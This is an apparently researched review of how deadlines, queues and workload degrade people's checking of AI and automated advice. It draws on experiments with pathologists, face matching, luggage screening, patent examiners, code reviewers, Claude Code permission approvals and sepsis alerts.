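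Klein told a 1995 workshop on wildland firefighting that NASA, the military and others had spent a lot of money on decision models that didn't work in the field. Aids based on these models had users list their options, weight the criteria and calculate the best choice. Klein considered the aids largely ineffective because people in a hurry have neither the time nor the information to do this. He was promoting a rival theory, so his assessment wasn't neutral. But a ranked list of responses does little for someone who has misidentified the situation. An aid might help them more by displaying the evidence that doesn't fit their current view.

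### Deliberating too long

Experts can also fail by thinking for too long. Psychologists use the term decision inertia when someone wants to act but keeps going over the same goals, options and possible consequences without committing. This is different from deciding to wait, which can be sensible.

Power and Alison, in *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*, interviewed 31 UK police, fire and ambulance commanders about especially difficult decisions. The commanders wanted to save lives but also to prevent further harm, for instance to their own crews, and they could imagine terrible outcomes whether they acted or not. They said experience and a sense of responsibility had given them the confidence to decide anyway. But they were describing their own past decisions, and commanders who had frozen might give a different account.

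Power and Alison summarise an earlier training exercise in which teams responded to a large aeroplane crashing over a city. Decision inertia occurred when goals were unclear, several teams were involved and there was no set deadline. More time would not have prevented it, but a firm deadline might have helped.

While an expert is stuck, an aid in approval mode does nothing, which may be the worst outcome if people are waiting for rescue. An aid in veto mode goes ahead even though the expert has serious, unresolved doubts. Agreeing beforehand on goals and on how to respond to particular events leaves less to argue over during the emergency.

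### Checking advice by recognition

An expert can sometimes check an aid's advice in seconds, by noticing that it doesn't fit the scene. Suppose an aid recommends fighting a house fire by spraying water through the back windows, because that is the quickest way to reach the flames. An experienced commander would probably reject this at once if people were still inside, since water from the back drives the fire deeper into the house. They wouldn't need to compare the plan with others or repeat the aid's calculations.

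However, the expert has to have looked at the scene. One officer whom Klein and colleagues interviewed led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what seemed to be the source of the fire at the back. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was getting very hot but was strangely quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues thought it more likely that he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they usually had in his experience.

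If an aid had told that officer to keep spraying, he would have had good reason to overrule it because he had felt the heat. A supervisor at headquarters with a floor plan and the same recommendation would have had no such reason, even with the same 23 years' experience. Similarly, a pathologist who reads the AI's estimate without examining the tissue has no good reason to overrule it. This is one reason it matters whether people see the advice before or after the evidence.

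Experts can catch advice that clashes with what they see just from their experience of similar situations, but some wrong advice looks plausible. For example, an AI tool might overcount tumour cells only on slides from one type of scanner, and its marks might look reasonable on every slide. To catch this error, a pathologist needs to have learned where that tool goes wrong. Kahneman and Klein's second condition, adequate opportunity to learn, then applies to the tool as well as to the tissue.

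That kind of practice can be scarce. Suppose an aid is wrong in one case out of 200 and a reviewer checks 40 cases a day, five days a week. The reviewer will encounter about one error a week. If the hospital follows up only one case in ten, the reviewer will learn about an error every ten weeks, or roughly five a year. If the aid made half as many mistakes, the reviewer would learn about only two or three a year. A software update could also make what the reviewer had learned out of date.

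Recognition also catches some kinds of error better than others. Fire commanders asked whether each option would work, but rarely whether another would work better. If they treat an aid's recommendation as the first option that comes to mind, they may reliably stop advice that would end in disaster but approve advice that is workable but inferior, much as the commander on the overpass never thought of the rope. Whether that is good enough depends on how much worse the inferior option is.

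Employers can use training to make up for some of the missing feedback. Klein recommended that reviews after an exercise show people how and why they misread the situation, as well as list their mistakes. People who check an aid could similarly work through past cases at a realistic pace and find out the answer after each one. These would include cases where the aid's advice looked right but was wrong.

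## How deadlines change the use of AI advice

In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate shown. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test needs. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without AI gave a wrong estimate after seeing the AI's wrong estimate.

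This happened 19 times with the ten-second countdown and 19 times without it. The resulting estimates missed the true percentage by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it. But the errors varied so much that 19 cases per group are too few to tell whether the countdown made them larger, and Rosbach and colleagues reported the difference without a significance test.

The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so wrong advice misled people more often than the figure suggests. In 67 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% line, which marks whether a sample contains enough tumour for the test. They had been wrong in 29 of these and right in 38, so the switches introduced more errors than they corrected. The advice still improved the experts' estimates of how much tumour the samples contained, reducing the average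 error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues call the 38 reversals automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of examining the evidence. It is only one cause of overreliance, since someone can also examine a difficult image carefully and still agree with a wrong estimate.

### Measuring the pull of advice

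A pathologist can move part of the way towards an AI's estimate without crossing the 25% line. To capture this, researchers use the weight of advice, which compares a person's initial estimate I, the advice A and the final estimate F:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. It is 0 if they stay at 20% and 1 if they move to 40%. A weight of about 0.5 is sensible when the person and the adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues review, people usually move only about 30% of the way toward the advice.

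The formula has no value when the initial estimate equals the advice, and it can go below 0 or above 1. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a variant that always stays between 0 and 1:

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. But some of the increase may not be reliance. Suppose the pathologist who first said 20% sees the AI's 40% and then says 10%. The ordinary formula gives −0.5 because they moved away from the advice, but the variant gives 0.25. It counts any change of mind over the two weeks as reliance, whatever its direction. If hurried estimates are more erratic, the measure will rise under a countdown even if nobody pays more attention to the AI.

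Rosbach and colleagues also ran a regression that accounts for direction. The weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This supports a real shift towards the AI, though erratic first estimates would get less weight in this regression too.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reports nearly the same averages, 0.49 and 0.55. Both papers cover 560 assessments, so they probably describe the same experiment rather than a replication. The earlier paper also reports that the experts' confidence hardly changed, from 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown to 3.63 with it, even though they relied on the AI slightly more under the countdown.

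Experts with more experience relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a manager shouldn't take a reviewer's confidence as a sign that they have checked the advice.

### Advice before or after a person's own answer

The order in which people see the evidence and the advice matters a lot when they are in a hurry. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. One rule might call for tranquilizers if the alien had a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure, and participants might first have to infer the low blood pressure from another rule.

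The best medicine scored 1, a medicine that worked but accounted for fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. A simulated aid recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. It also named an intermediate symptom to explain each recommendation.

Some participants saw the advice together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of these two arrangements and puzzles without advice, and a fourth group never got advice. Time pressure came from a 60-second timer on each alien puzzle. The timer turned red at zero, but participants could continue. People who answered first had another 20 seconds to reconsider.

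In one experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. When advice came first, they accepted 51% of the inferior or wrong recommendations without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who had worked with timers kept hurrying after the timers were gone, so their later shifts were a flawed measure of how they would have behaved without any time pressure.

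Outside the laboratory, too, reviewers who learn to check quickly during a busy week may keep doing so when the work slows down. A manager who measures the share of errors they catch only in quiet periods may never see how well they could have done without that habit.

Swaroop and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers. The two numbers in each cell are the results without and with timers.

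| Assistance | Average score | Seconds per alien | Bad recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

When people saw the advice first, the share of bad recommendations they caught fell from 59% to 41% under the timers. People who answered first also accepted more bad recommendations under the timers, but the increase was smaller. But half of the bad recommendations were medicines that would have worked, and accepting one of those counted as overreliance, the same as accepting a wrong one. Some participants may have noticed that a recommendation would work and sensibly moved on, much as fire commanders take the first workable option.

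Scores hardly dropped, and they didn't differ reliably between the three kinds of assistance. Following the aid quickly helped when it was right, which made up for much of the harm when it was wrong. People who saw the advice first were also the fastest under the timers. Based on the averages, they earned about 1.08 points a minute, compared with 0.83 for people who answered first and 0.70 for people without advice.

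The aid alone would have scored 0.70 without taking up anyone's time. A person who saw its advice first added 0.04 to that score in 41 seconds when hurried, and 0.07 in 76 seconds when unhurried. Whether either gain justifies the time depends on how much harm a wrong prescription does and what else the person could be doing.

Participants varied widely around these averages. Even under the timers, the half who overrelied less scored higher than the aid alone, while the other half didn't. Someone's overreliance in the first ten minutes predicted their overreliance in the last ten, but personality questionnaires didn't reliably predict it. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under the timers, people who tended to overrely scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same either way but took longer when they had to answer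 first.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, also found an advantage to inspecting before seeing the aid's advice. Their participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. When the advice came before the inspection, the shorter limit made performance worse with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit made performance worse only for people without the aid. Advice that follows a rushed inspection can offset some of the loss in performance, because time pressure doesn't affect the aid. Even so, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

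Examining a case before seeing an AI's advice gives people less protection if they can't examine it again afterward. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 members of the public pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants said whether the photos showed the same person, then saw a simulated facial-recognition system's answer and gave their final one. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

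Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of cases after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. Their initial answers were worse after two seconds, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more chances to switch. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean they trusted the system more when rushed.

When the system was wrong, it led people to abandon correct answers at every speed. Accuracy on those pairs fell by 44% between the initial and final answers after two seconds, and by 31% after ten. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

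People's confidence in their own answers mattered more. When the system was wrong about a pair, participants switched to its verdict after 33% of the initial answers they had labelled a guess, but after only 7% of those they had labelled definite. Having to answer before seeing the advice gives people an answer to defend, but they may not be confident in it after a two-second look.

### Which part of the decision gets shorter

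A deadline can cut the time people have to look at the evidence or to weigh the AI's advice after forming a view. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied the two separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. In spatial reasoning and counting tasks, participants answered on their own, then saw an AI suggestion before giving a final answer. The effect of the time to look at the evidence depended on the task. Participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final answer.

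So people followed the advice less when they had less time to weigh it, the opposite of what happened with Swaroop and colleagues' advice-first puzzles. A likely reason is that hurried people do whatever takes least effort. That means accepting advice that is already on the screen when they start, or keeping their own answer if they have already given one. Veto mode and approval mode differ in a similar way, since the outcome there also depends on what happens if the person does nothing.

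Later accounts of this research differ. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Cao and colleagues found that people relied on the AI less when they had less time to give a final answer. Hou and colleagues, reviewing research on AI and time pressure, write that people are less likely to follow advice blindly when they have enough time after it appears. Both can be true, because someone with an extra ten seconds might accept more of the right suggestions and also catch more of the wrong ones. The finding in Cao and colleagues' summary is about how often people followed the AI, so it can't show on its own whether they followed it wisely.

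When advice comes first, extra time seems to help people move away from it. Rosbach and colleagues describe an experiment by Rastogi and others in which participants predicted students' performance with AI help. Those with less time stayed closer to the AI's prediction.

### Explanations take time to read

Designers often have an aid show its reasoning so that people can check its advice better, but a person in a hurry may not have time to use the explanation. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (2024), participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They made these decisions less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25. More information about the basis for the advice improved their accuracy but didn't cancel the harm from the shorter limit.

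In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tested explanations of AI advice by asking 302 crowdworkers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Unaided, people get this right only about 55% of the time. Participants answered first, then saw the verdict of a real but simple classifier. The researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Some participants saw only the verdict, some also saw the words that had influenced it, and some saw an explanation written by ChatGPT.

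In the timed rounds, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They took 20 seconds on average, so they hurried more than they needed to. With either kind of explanation, time pressure made them less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong, and less likely to correct a wrong answer when the advice was right. Both effects were strongest with ChatGPT's explanations.

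Haduong and Smith conclude that the time limit led people to rely more on the AI, and one participant said, "For the timed cases, I ended up relying on the AI's decision". But the results look more like people getting worse at telling good advice from bad, because greater reliance alone would have led them to accept more of the right advice as well as more of the wrong. ChatGPT's explanations were little help, since it could write one for either verdict on the same review.

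Haduong and Smith tested other pressures besides the time limit. In other rounds, participants lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. They spent 40% longer on their initial judgement and 10% longer on the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed, because the task was so hard that extra care gave them little more information to use.

### How good the aid is

If an aid is much better than the person checking it, time pressure can improve the result by stopping the person from interfering. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice and Keller, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task using an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which raised overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and lowered it when the aid was not.

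*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, a follow-up, found that people with enough time tended to ignore the reliable aid's recommendations and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply, and their results matched or exceeded the aid's. This is good evidence for giving a reliable aid more autonomy when time is short, but a poor argument for keeping a hurried person in the loop, because people improved by checking the aid less.

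An aid's accuracy has to be judged against the accuracy of the people using it. In Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey's *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), 45 novices had five or ten seconds to search each X-ray image for guns and knives by moving a small window over it with the mouse. In half of the trials, a coloured signal first indicated whether the bag contained a weapon, and it was right 85% of the time. In every 60 bags, it gave eight false alarms and missed one weapon.

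The signal lowered performance overall, probably because it was no better than the novices were without it. Novices given five seconds also detected weapons less well than those given ten, and they uncovered less of the bags that contained no weapon. A screener can stop after finding a knife but has to search the whole bag to be sure it is safe. A short limit therefore cuts off searches that have found nothing so far, and some of those bags will contain a weapon.

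People may also process advice differently when an aid is more accurate. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) had participants look for aircraft on course to conflict, with an aid that was right either 75% or 95% of the time. The study fitted an evidence accumulation model to their choices and response times. People mainly treated the 75% aid as an adviser, but they treated the 95% aid's advice as evidence that contributed directly to their decision. This is a stronger influence than a head start because it lasts throughout the decision.

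Participants who were right despite wrong advice took longer than they did in comparable decisions without an aid. The experiment didn't test deadlines, but its result suggests that a time limit based on how long people need to decide alone would be too short when they need to overrule an aid.

People who are short of time may also turn to an aid more often without using it differently. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match missiles to missions and changed the timing requirements near the end. Participants used the automation more often under time pressure, but their approach to solving the problem did not change significantly.

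### Advice that people set aside

People can also reject correct advice. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, the system was wrong on only six of the 78 pairs, so anyone who always agreed with it would have scored 92%. Participants' final answers were right 79% of the time. Even if they had got all six of those pairs wrong, more than 60% of their final mistakes would have come from pairs where the system was right. For these participants, false rejections were a bigger problem than overreliance at all three speeds.

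Rosbach and colleagues note that the pathologists also resisted advice that contradicted their earlier answer, whether or not the advice was correct. Some resistance makes sense for an expert who often does better than the AI. But Hua and colleagues' participants overruled the system too often, even though they knew it was right 92.3% of the time. Their own initial answers were right only 65% of the time.

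In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to decide whether to launch drone strikes in a simulation. Participants had either 15 seconds or 4 seconds to decide. In some scenarios, a strike offered a military advantage but posed a high risk to civilians or infrastructure. In half of the conditions, participants saw an AI recommendation after the scenario details.

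Salatino and colleagues expected hurried participants to rely on the AI more and to decide differently as a result. They reported no effect of the time limit or the AI on how often participants attacked. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where a strike was clearly justified, 2% of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60% of the morally difficult ones. But the attack rate is an imprecise measure of reliance, because if the AI recommended some strikes and advised against others, participants could have followed it more closely without changing the overall rate.

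The participants did feel less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. It was 73 when they had 15 seconds and 71 when they had 4. These changes are small and come from a simulation, but they suggest that keeping a person in charge so that somebody feels accountable may work less well when that person has AI advice or little time.

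## How checking degrades when cases arrive faster than they can be reviewed

Most of the experiments on AI advice set a time limit for each case, but a queue creates a different problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy in Congested Environments* gives the example of a triage nurse in a crowded emergency department, who has no time limit for any one patient and can always order another test. Each test also delays everyone in the waiting room, so the nurse has to weigh a better diagnosis for one patient against a longer wait for all the others.

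### A queue with one reviewer

In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and one reviewer deals with them in order. If the reviewer can complete μ cases an hour and λ cases arrive, then:

mean time to clear a case = 1 / (μ − λ)

(The formula assumes that the length of a check varies a lot, with many short checks and a few long ones.)

Suppose a check takes two minutes on average, so μ is 30 an hour. When 20 cases arrive an hour, each takes an average of six minutes to clear, with four spent waiting and two being checked. When 27 arrive an hour, the average rises to 20 minutes. The reviewer can still keep up on average, but has only a tenth of the hour free instead of a third, so a new cluster of cases often arrives before the last one has cleared.

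The table gives the mean number of minutes to clear a case for three average lengths of check.

| Cases arriving per hour | 2.1-minute check | 2-minute check | 1.4-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 27 | 38 | 20 | 3.8 |
| 40 | grows without limit | grows without limit | 21 |

Spending six more seconds on each case adds one minute to the total wait when 20 cases arrive an hour, and 18 minutes when 27 arrive. A reviewer who becomes slightly more thorough in a busy week could nearly double everyone's wait without noticing any difference in their own work.

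When 40 cases arrive an hour, the queue keeps growing unless checks average less than 1.5 minutes. With two-minute checks, the backlog reaches 30 cases after three hours. It then takes another three hours to clear if arrivals drop to 20 an hour, or ten hours if they drop only to 27. The pressure to hurry can therefore last much longer than the surge.

Reviewers working through a queue set their own pace, with no fixed cutoff for each case, and they may shorten their checks so gradually that neither they nor their managers notice. A pathologist with a ten-second countdown, by contrast, can use all ten seconds without making anyone else wait.

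### How much testing is worth the wait

Shorter checks can be the right response to a long queue. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) models how much testing is best when other people are waiting. In the model, each customer is one of two types, and each test gives imperfect evidence about which. The diagnostician should keep testing until they are sure enough either way. They should require less certainty as the queue grows and, under some further conditions, with each test already done on the same customer.

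As a simplified example, suppose a reviewer can test an aid's recommendation, and each test is right 80% of the time. A wrong verdict in either direction adds a loss of 1, and each test adds a loss of 0.02 for every case it delays, including the one under review.

If the reviewer thinks the recommendation has a 50% chance of being wrong, deciding now has an expected cost of 0.5. Deciding after one test has an expected cost of 0.2, so the test is worth 0.3. If the chance is 30%, the test is worth only 0.1. At 20% or below it is worth nothing, because one result couldn't change the verdict. Looking one test ahead, the reviewer should therefore test only in these ranges:

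| Cases held up | Cost of one test | Test if the chance that the aid is wrong is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 22% to 78% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 30% to 70% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 40% to 60% |
| 16 | 0.32 | never |

Alizamir and colleagues also found that, in their model, a reviewer should sometimes decide against the test results, but only when the queue is long. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the aid is wrong, and one test indicating an error raises that to 31%. The reviewer should test again if no other cases are waiting, but should accept the recommendation despite the test result if nine more have arrived in the meantime.

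The range of doubt should shrink further when cases are more ambiguous before any testing, even though ambiguous cases seem to need more tests. The cases waiting in the queue are ambiguous too, so the reviewer's time is presumably worth more on those cases.

None of this justifies rushing when waiting does no harm. If delay costs nothing, the range stays equally wide however long the queue is.

People also seem to strike this balance poorly. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* tested a model of this kind in the laboratory. Participants stopped testing too soon when the queue was short and more testing would have added little delay. When the queue was long, they stopped too late, especially if the best choice was to decide without a test or before a result came back. As a result, accuracy was lower and congestion higher than necessary. If reviewers of AI advice behave similarly,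 a manager could raise the catch rate just by getting them to check more thoroughly in quiet periods.

In *Search Under Accumulated Pressure* (2022), Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun found that when cases pile up, the decision maker should first settle some of the waiting cases without investigating them, and only later cut short the investigation under way. With an AI aid, this could mean accepting its advice on some cases without reviewing them, so reviewers would need a way to choose which ones.

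### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The US Patent Office gives examiners a set number of hours per application and reduces it with each promotion, so it has in effect spent years testing what happens when reviewers get less time. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at pay grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. For simple tools, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used records of 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. They compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, so differences between lenient and strict examiners couldn't explain the results. As examiners rose from GS-7 to GS-14 and their allotted time per application roughly halved, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points,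 depending on how the analysis handled experience and other factors. The office as a whole granted 68% of applications, and Frakes and Wasserman estimate that this share would fall by about 14 percentage points if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner.

Grant rates rose even at the earlier promotions, which changed examiners' hours but didn't let them sign off their own work. That authority comes only with the last two promotions, so although it might make examiners more lenient, it doesn't explain the earlier rises. Growing experience doesn't fit the pattern well either, because grant rates jumped on promotion to GS-14 and then drifted down over the following years.

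The extra time pressure also affected some parts of the check more than others. Examiners with fewer hours did less searching of their own for earlier inventions and were less likely to reject an application as obvious. Obviousness rejections take particularly long because the examiner may have to piece together several earlier documents. Like the pharmacist who skips the kidney results, a hurried examiner will therefore keep missing the same kind of flaw.

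An examiner who can't state a reason to reject an application must grant it. This is close to veto mode, where an unfinished check counts as approval, and it helps explain why less time led to more grants. If examiners had instead needed to prove that an invention deserved a patent, the same cut in review time might have led to more wrongful rejections.

Grant rates alone can't show that the extra patents were mistakes. But owners were less likely to renew patents granted after these promotions, and later patents generally cited them less, so the extra ones were probably weaker on average. Supervisors usually assign applications at random within a technical field, so examiners didn't get easier applications as they were promoted. In a surge, by contrast, the mix of cases usually changes too.

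### Radiologists and pharmacists

In a more direct test, five radiologists each read 12 abdominal and pelvic CT scans at their normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They had major misses in 6 of the 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of the 60 at double speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried. The difference was statistically significant, but with so few radiologists its size is very uncertain. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites a much smaller estimate, that doubling the examination rate raises the risk of overlooking something by 25%.

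Records of ordinary work don't show such a clear pattern. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison in which CT reports with discrepancies took 25.8 minutes on average and control reports took 25.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were only 27 of these CT exams. In Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, two critics complain that much of the research relies on a few radiologists reading a few scans.

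In ordinary work, radiologists can slow down for difficult scans, which are also the ones they are most likely to misread. Errors can therefore be associated with long reading times even if hurrying causes errors, just as professional chess players often make weaker moves after their longest thoughts. In *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*, Madden Yee reports a study in which errors were associated with both longer reading times for individual scans and busier shifts. A hospital that looks only at time per scan could conclude that its fastest readings are its safest and miss the effect of total workload.

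Pharmacists do a job even closer to checking an aid, because they verify decisions that someone else has made. Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely?* (2015) summarises a study of 50 pharmacists at a large Houston hospital, who made more mistakes when they had more orders to verify. The study covered 1,887,751 orders and found 92 error events, or about one in 20,500. That count includes only errors that were discovered, so it would miss a harmful dose approved by a busy pharmacist if nobody connected it with the patient's decline.

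In *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics*, Malone, Abarca and colleagues (2007) combined a survey of pharmacies in 18 US metropolitan areas with insurance claims, which show when a patient received two drugs that may be dangerous together. Pharmacies with a heavier workload per pharmacist tended to dispense more of these combinations. Some may have been deliberate, since a doctor and pharmacist can knowingly accept the risk, but claims can also reveal missed warnings that nobody reported as errors.

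### Twice as much code per reviewer

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code in a pull request, which a colleague can read before the change is merged into the product. AI tools have made writing code much faster, but reviewers have no more time than before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer.

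By April 2026, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many on average. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

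The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so these figures don't measure the catch rate. But reviewers had twice as much code to read, so the number of changes worth commenting on very likely rose, even though the number they commented on did not.

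Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision. The thinner review therefore probably came from the volume of work.

Thorough review also stayed slow. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more pull requests skipped thorough review.

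The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not increase, and He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that share could have held steady even if human reviewers were catching fewer of the bugs. Suppose 10% of proposed changes contain a serious bug and reviewers catch 60% of them. Then 4% of all proposed changes get through with a serious bug. If better AI tools cut the share with serious bugs to 5% but reviewers caught only 20% of them, 4% would still get through. The automated reviewers could also have caught bugs that people missed.

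Reverts are also a late and incomplete measure of bugs. Someone has to notice the problem, trace it to a particular change, and decide to undo that change instead of fixing it. These steps may take longer when fewer people have read the code. He et al. acknowledge that their measures can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

### Hundreds of permission requests

An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors and counting how many of them the reviewers stop. Anthropic did this with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. In approval mode, a user may have to answer dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day.

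Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Neither number measures how carefully people checked. Suppose 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A user who rejects those 5 and 25 harmless ones has the same 97% approval rate as a user who rejects 30 harmless ones and approves all 5 dangerous ones.

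In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a test environment, and each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% of testers who saw it early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered at least 50 requests.

This is much better evidence of poor checking than the approval rate, although it may exaggerate the problem. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it also had a commercial reason to show that the manual process works badly.

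The drop from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start. Repetition is still a plausible cause, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people stop paying close attention after many approvals. If repetition is the cause, people can check less carefully as requests accumulate, even when they can take as long as they like over each one.

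Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Someone may reject a safe plan because they want a different feature, so the higher rate doesn't show that users caught more errors. But it suggests that the same people will stop and disagree when a request involves something they understand and care about.

### When the cases change too

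In the queueing model, a surge brings more of the same cases. In practice it often brings different ones, and an aid that was accurate on the usual cases may make more mistakes on the new ones. The number of wrong recommendations that get through in an hour is:

cases per hour × share the aid gets wrong × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose 20 cases normally arrive each hour, the aid is wrong on 5%, and reviewers catch 80% of its errors. One error gets through every five hours. In a surge, the number of cases doubles, the aid's error rate doubles to 10%, and the catch rate falls to 50%. Two errors now get through every hour, ten times the normal rate. A manager who planned only for the extra cases would have expected the rate to double.

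Hospitals faced a sudden change of this kind when COVID-19 arrived in early 2020. Many used the Epic Sepsis Model, an AI system that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

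The cancellation of planned operations, which left hospitals with sicker patients on average, can't fully explain the rise in alerts. Even if only patients who wouldn't have triggered an alert had left, the share of patients with alerts would have risen to just 14%, and the number of alerts wouldn't have risen. Either the new patients were more likely to have sepsis or something like it, or the model was misclassifying COVID-19 as sepsis, or both. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, so they couldn't tell how much each contributed.

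The two possibilities have opposite implications for whether staff should trust an alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports on a sepsis model in more ordinary conditions, where sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospital stays. The model detected 62% of those cases and wrongly flagged 12.4% of the other stays, which meant about six false alerts for every true one.

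If sepsis became twice as common and nothing else changed, there would be fewer than three false alerts for every true one, and each alert would deserve more attention. If instead a new virus caused the model to flag 25% of patients without sepsis, there would be about twelve false alerts per true one. Nurses would see more alerts in both situations and couldn't tell from the number of alerts alone whether to trust them more or less.

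The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many. This spared the staff, but it may also have deprived patients of a benefit. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, which combined 18 studies, found that patients had a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used sepsis alerts. Those studies don't show how much alerts helped during the pandemic, when even a correct one might have led staff towards treatment designed for bacterial infections.

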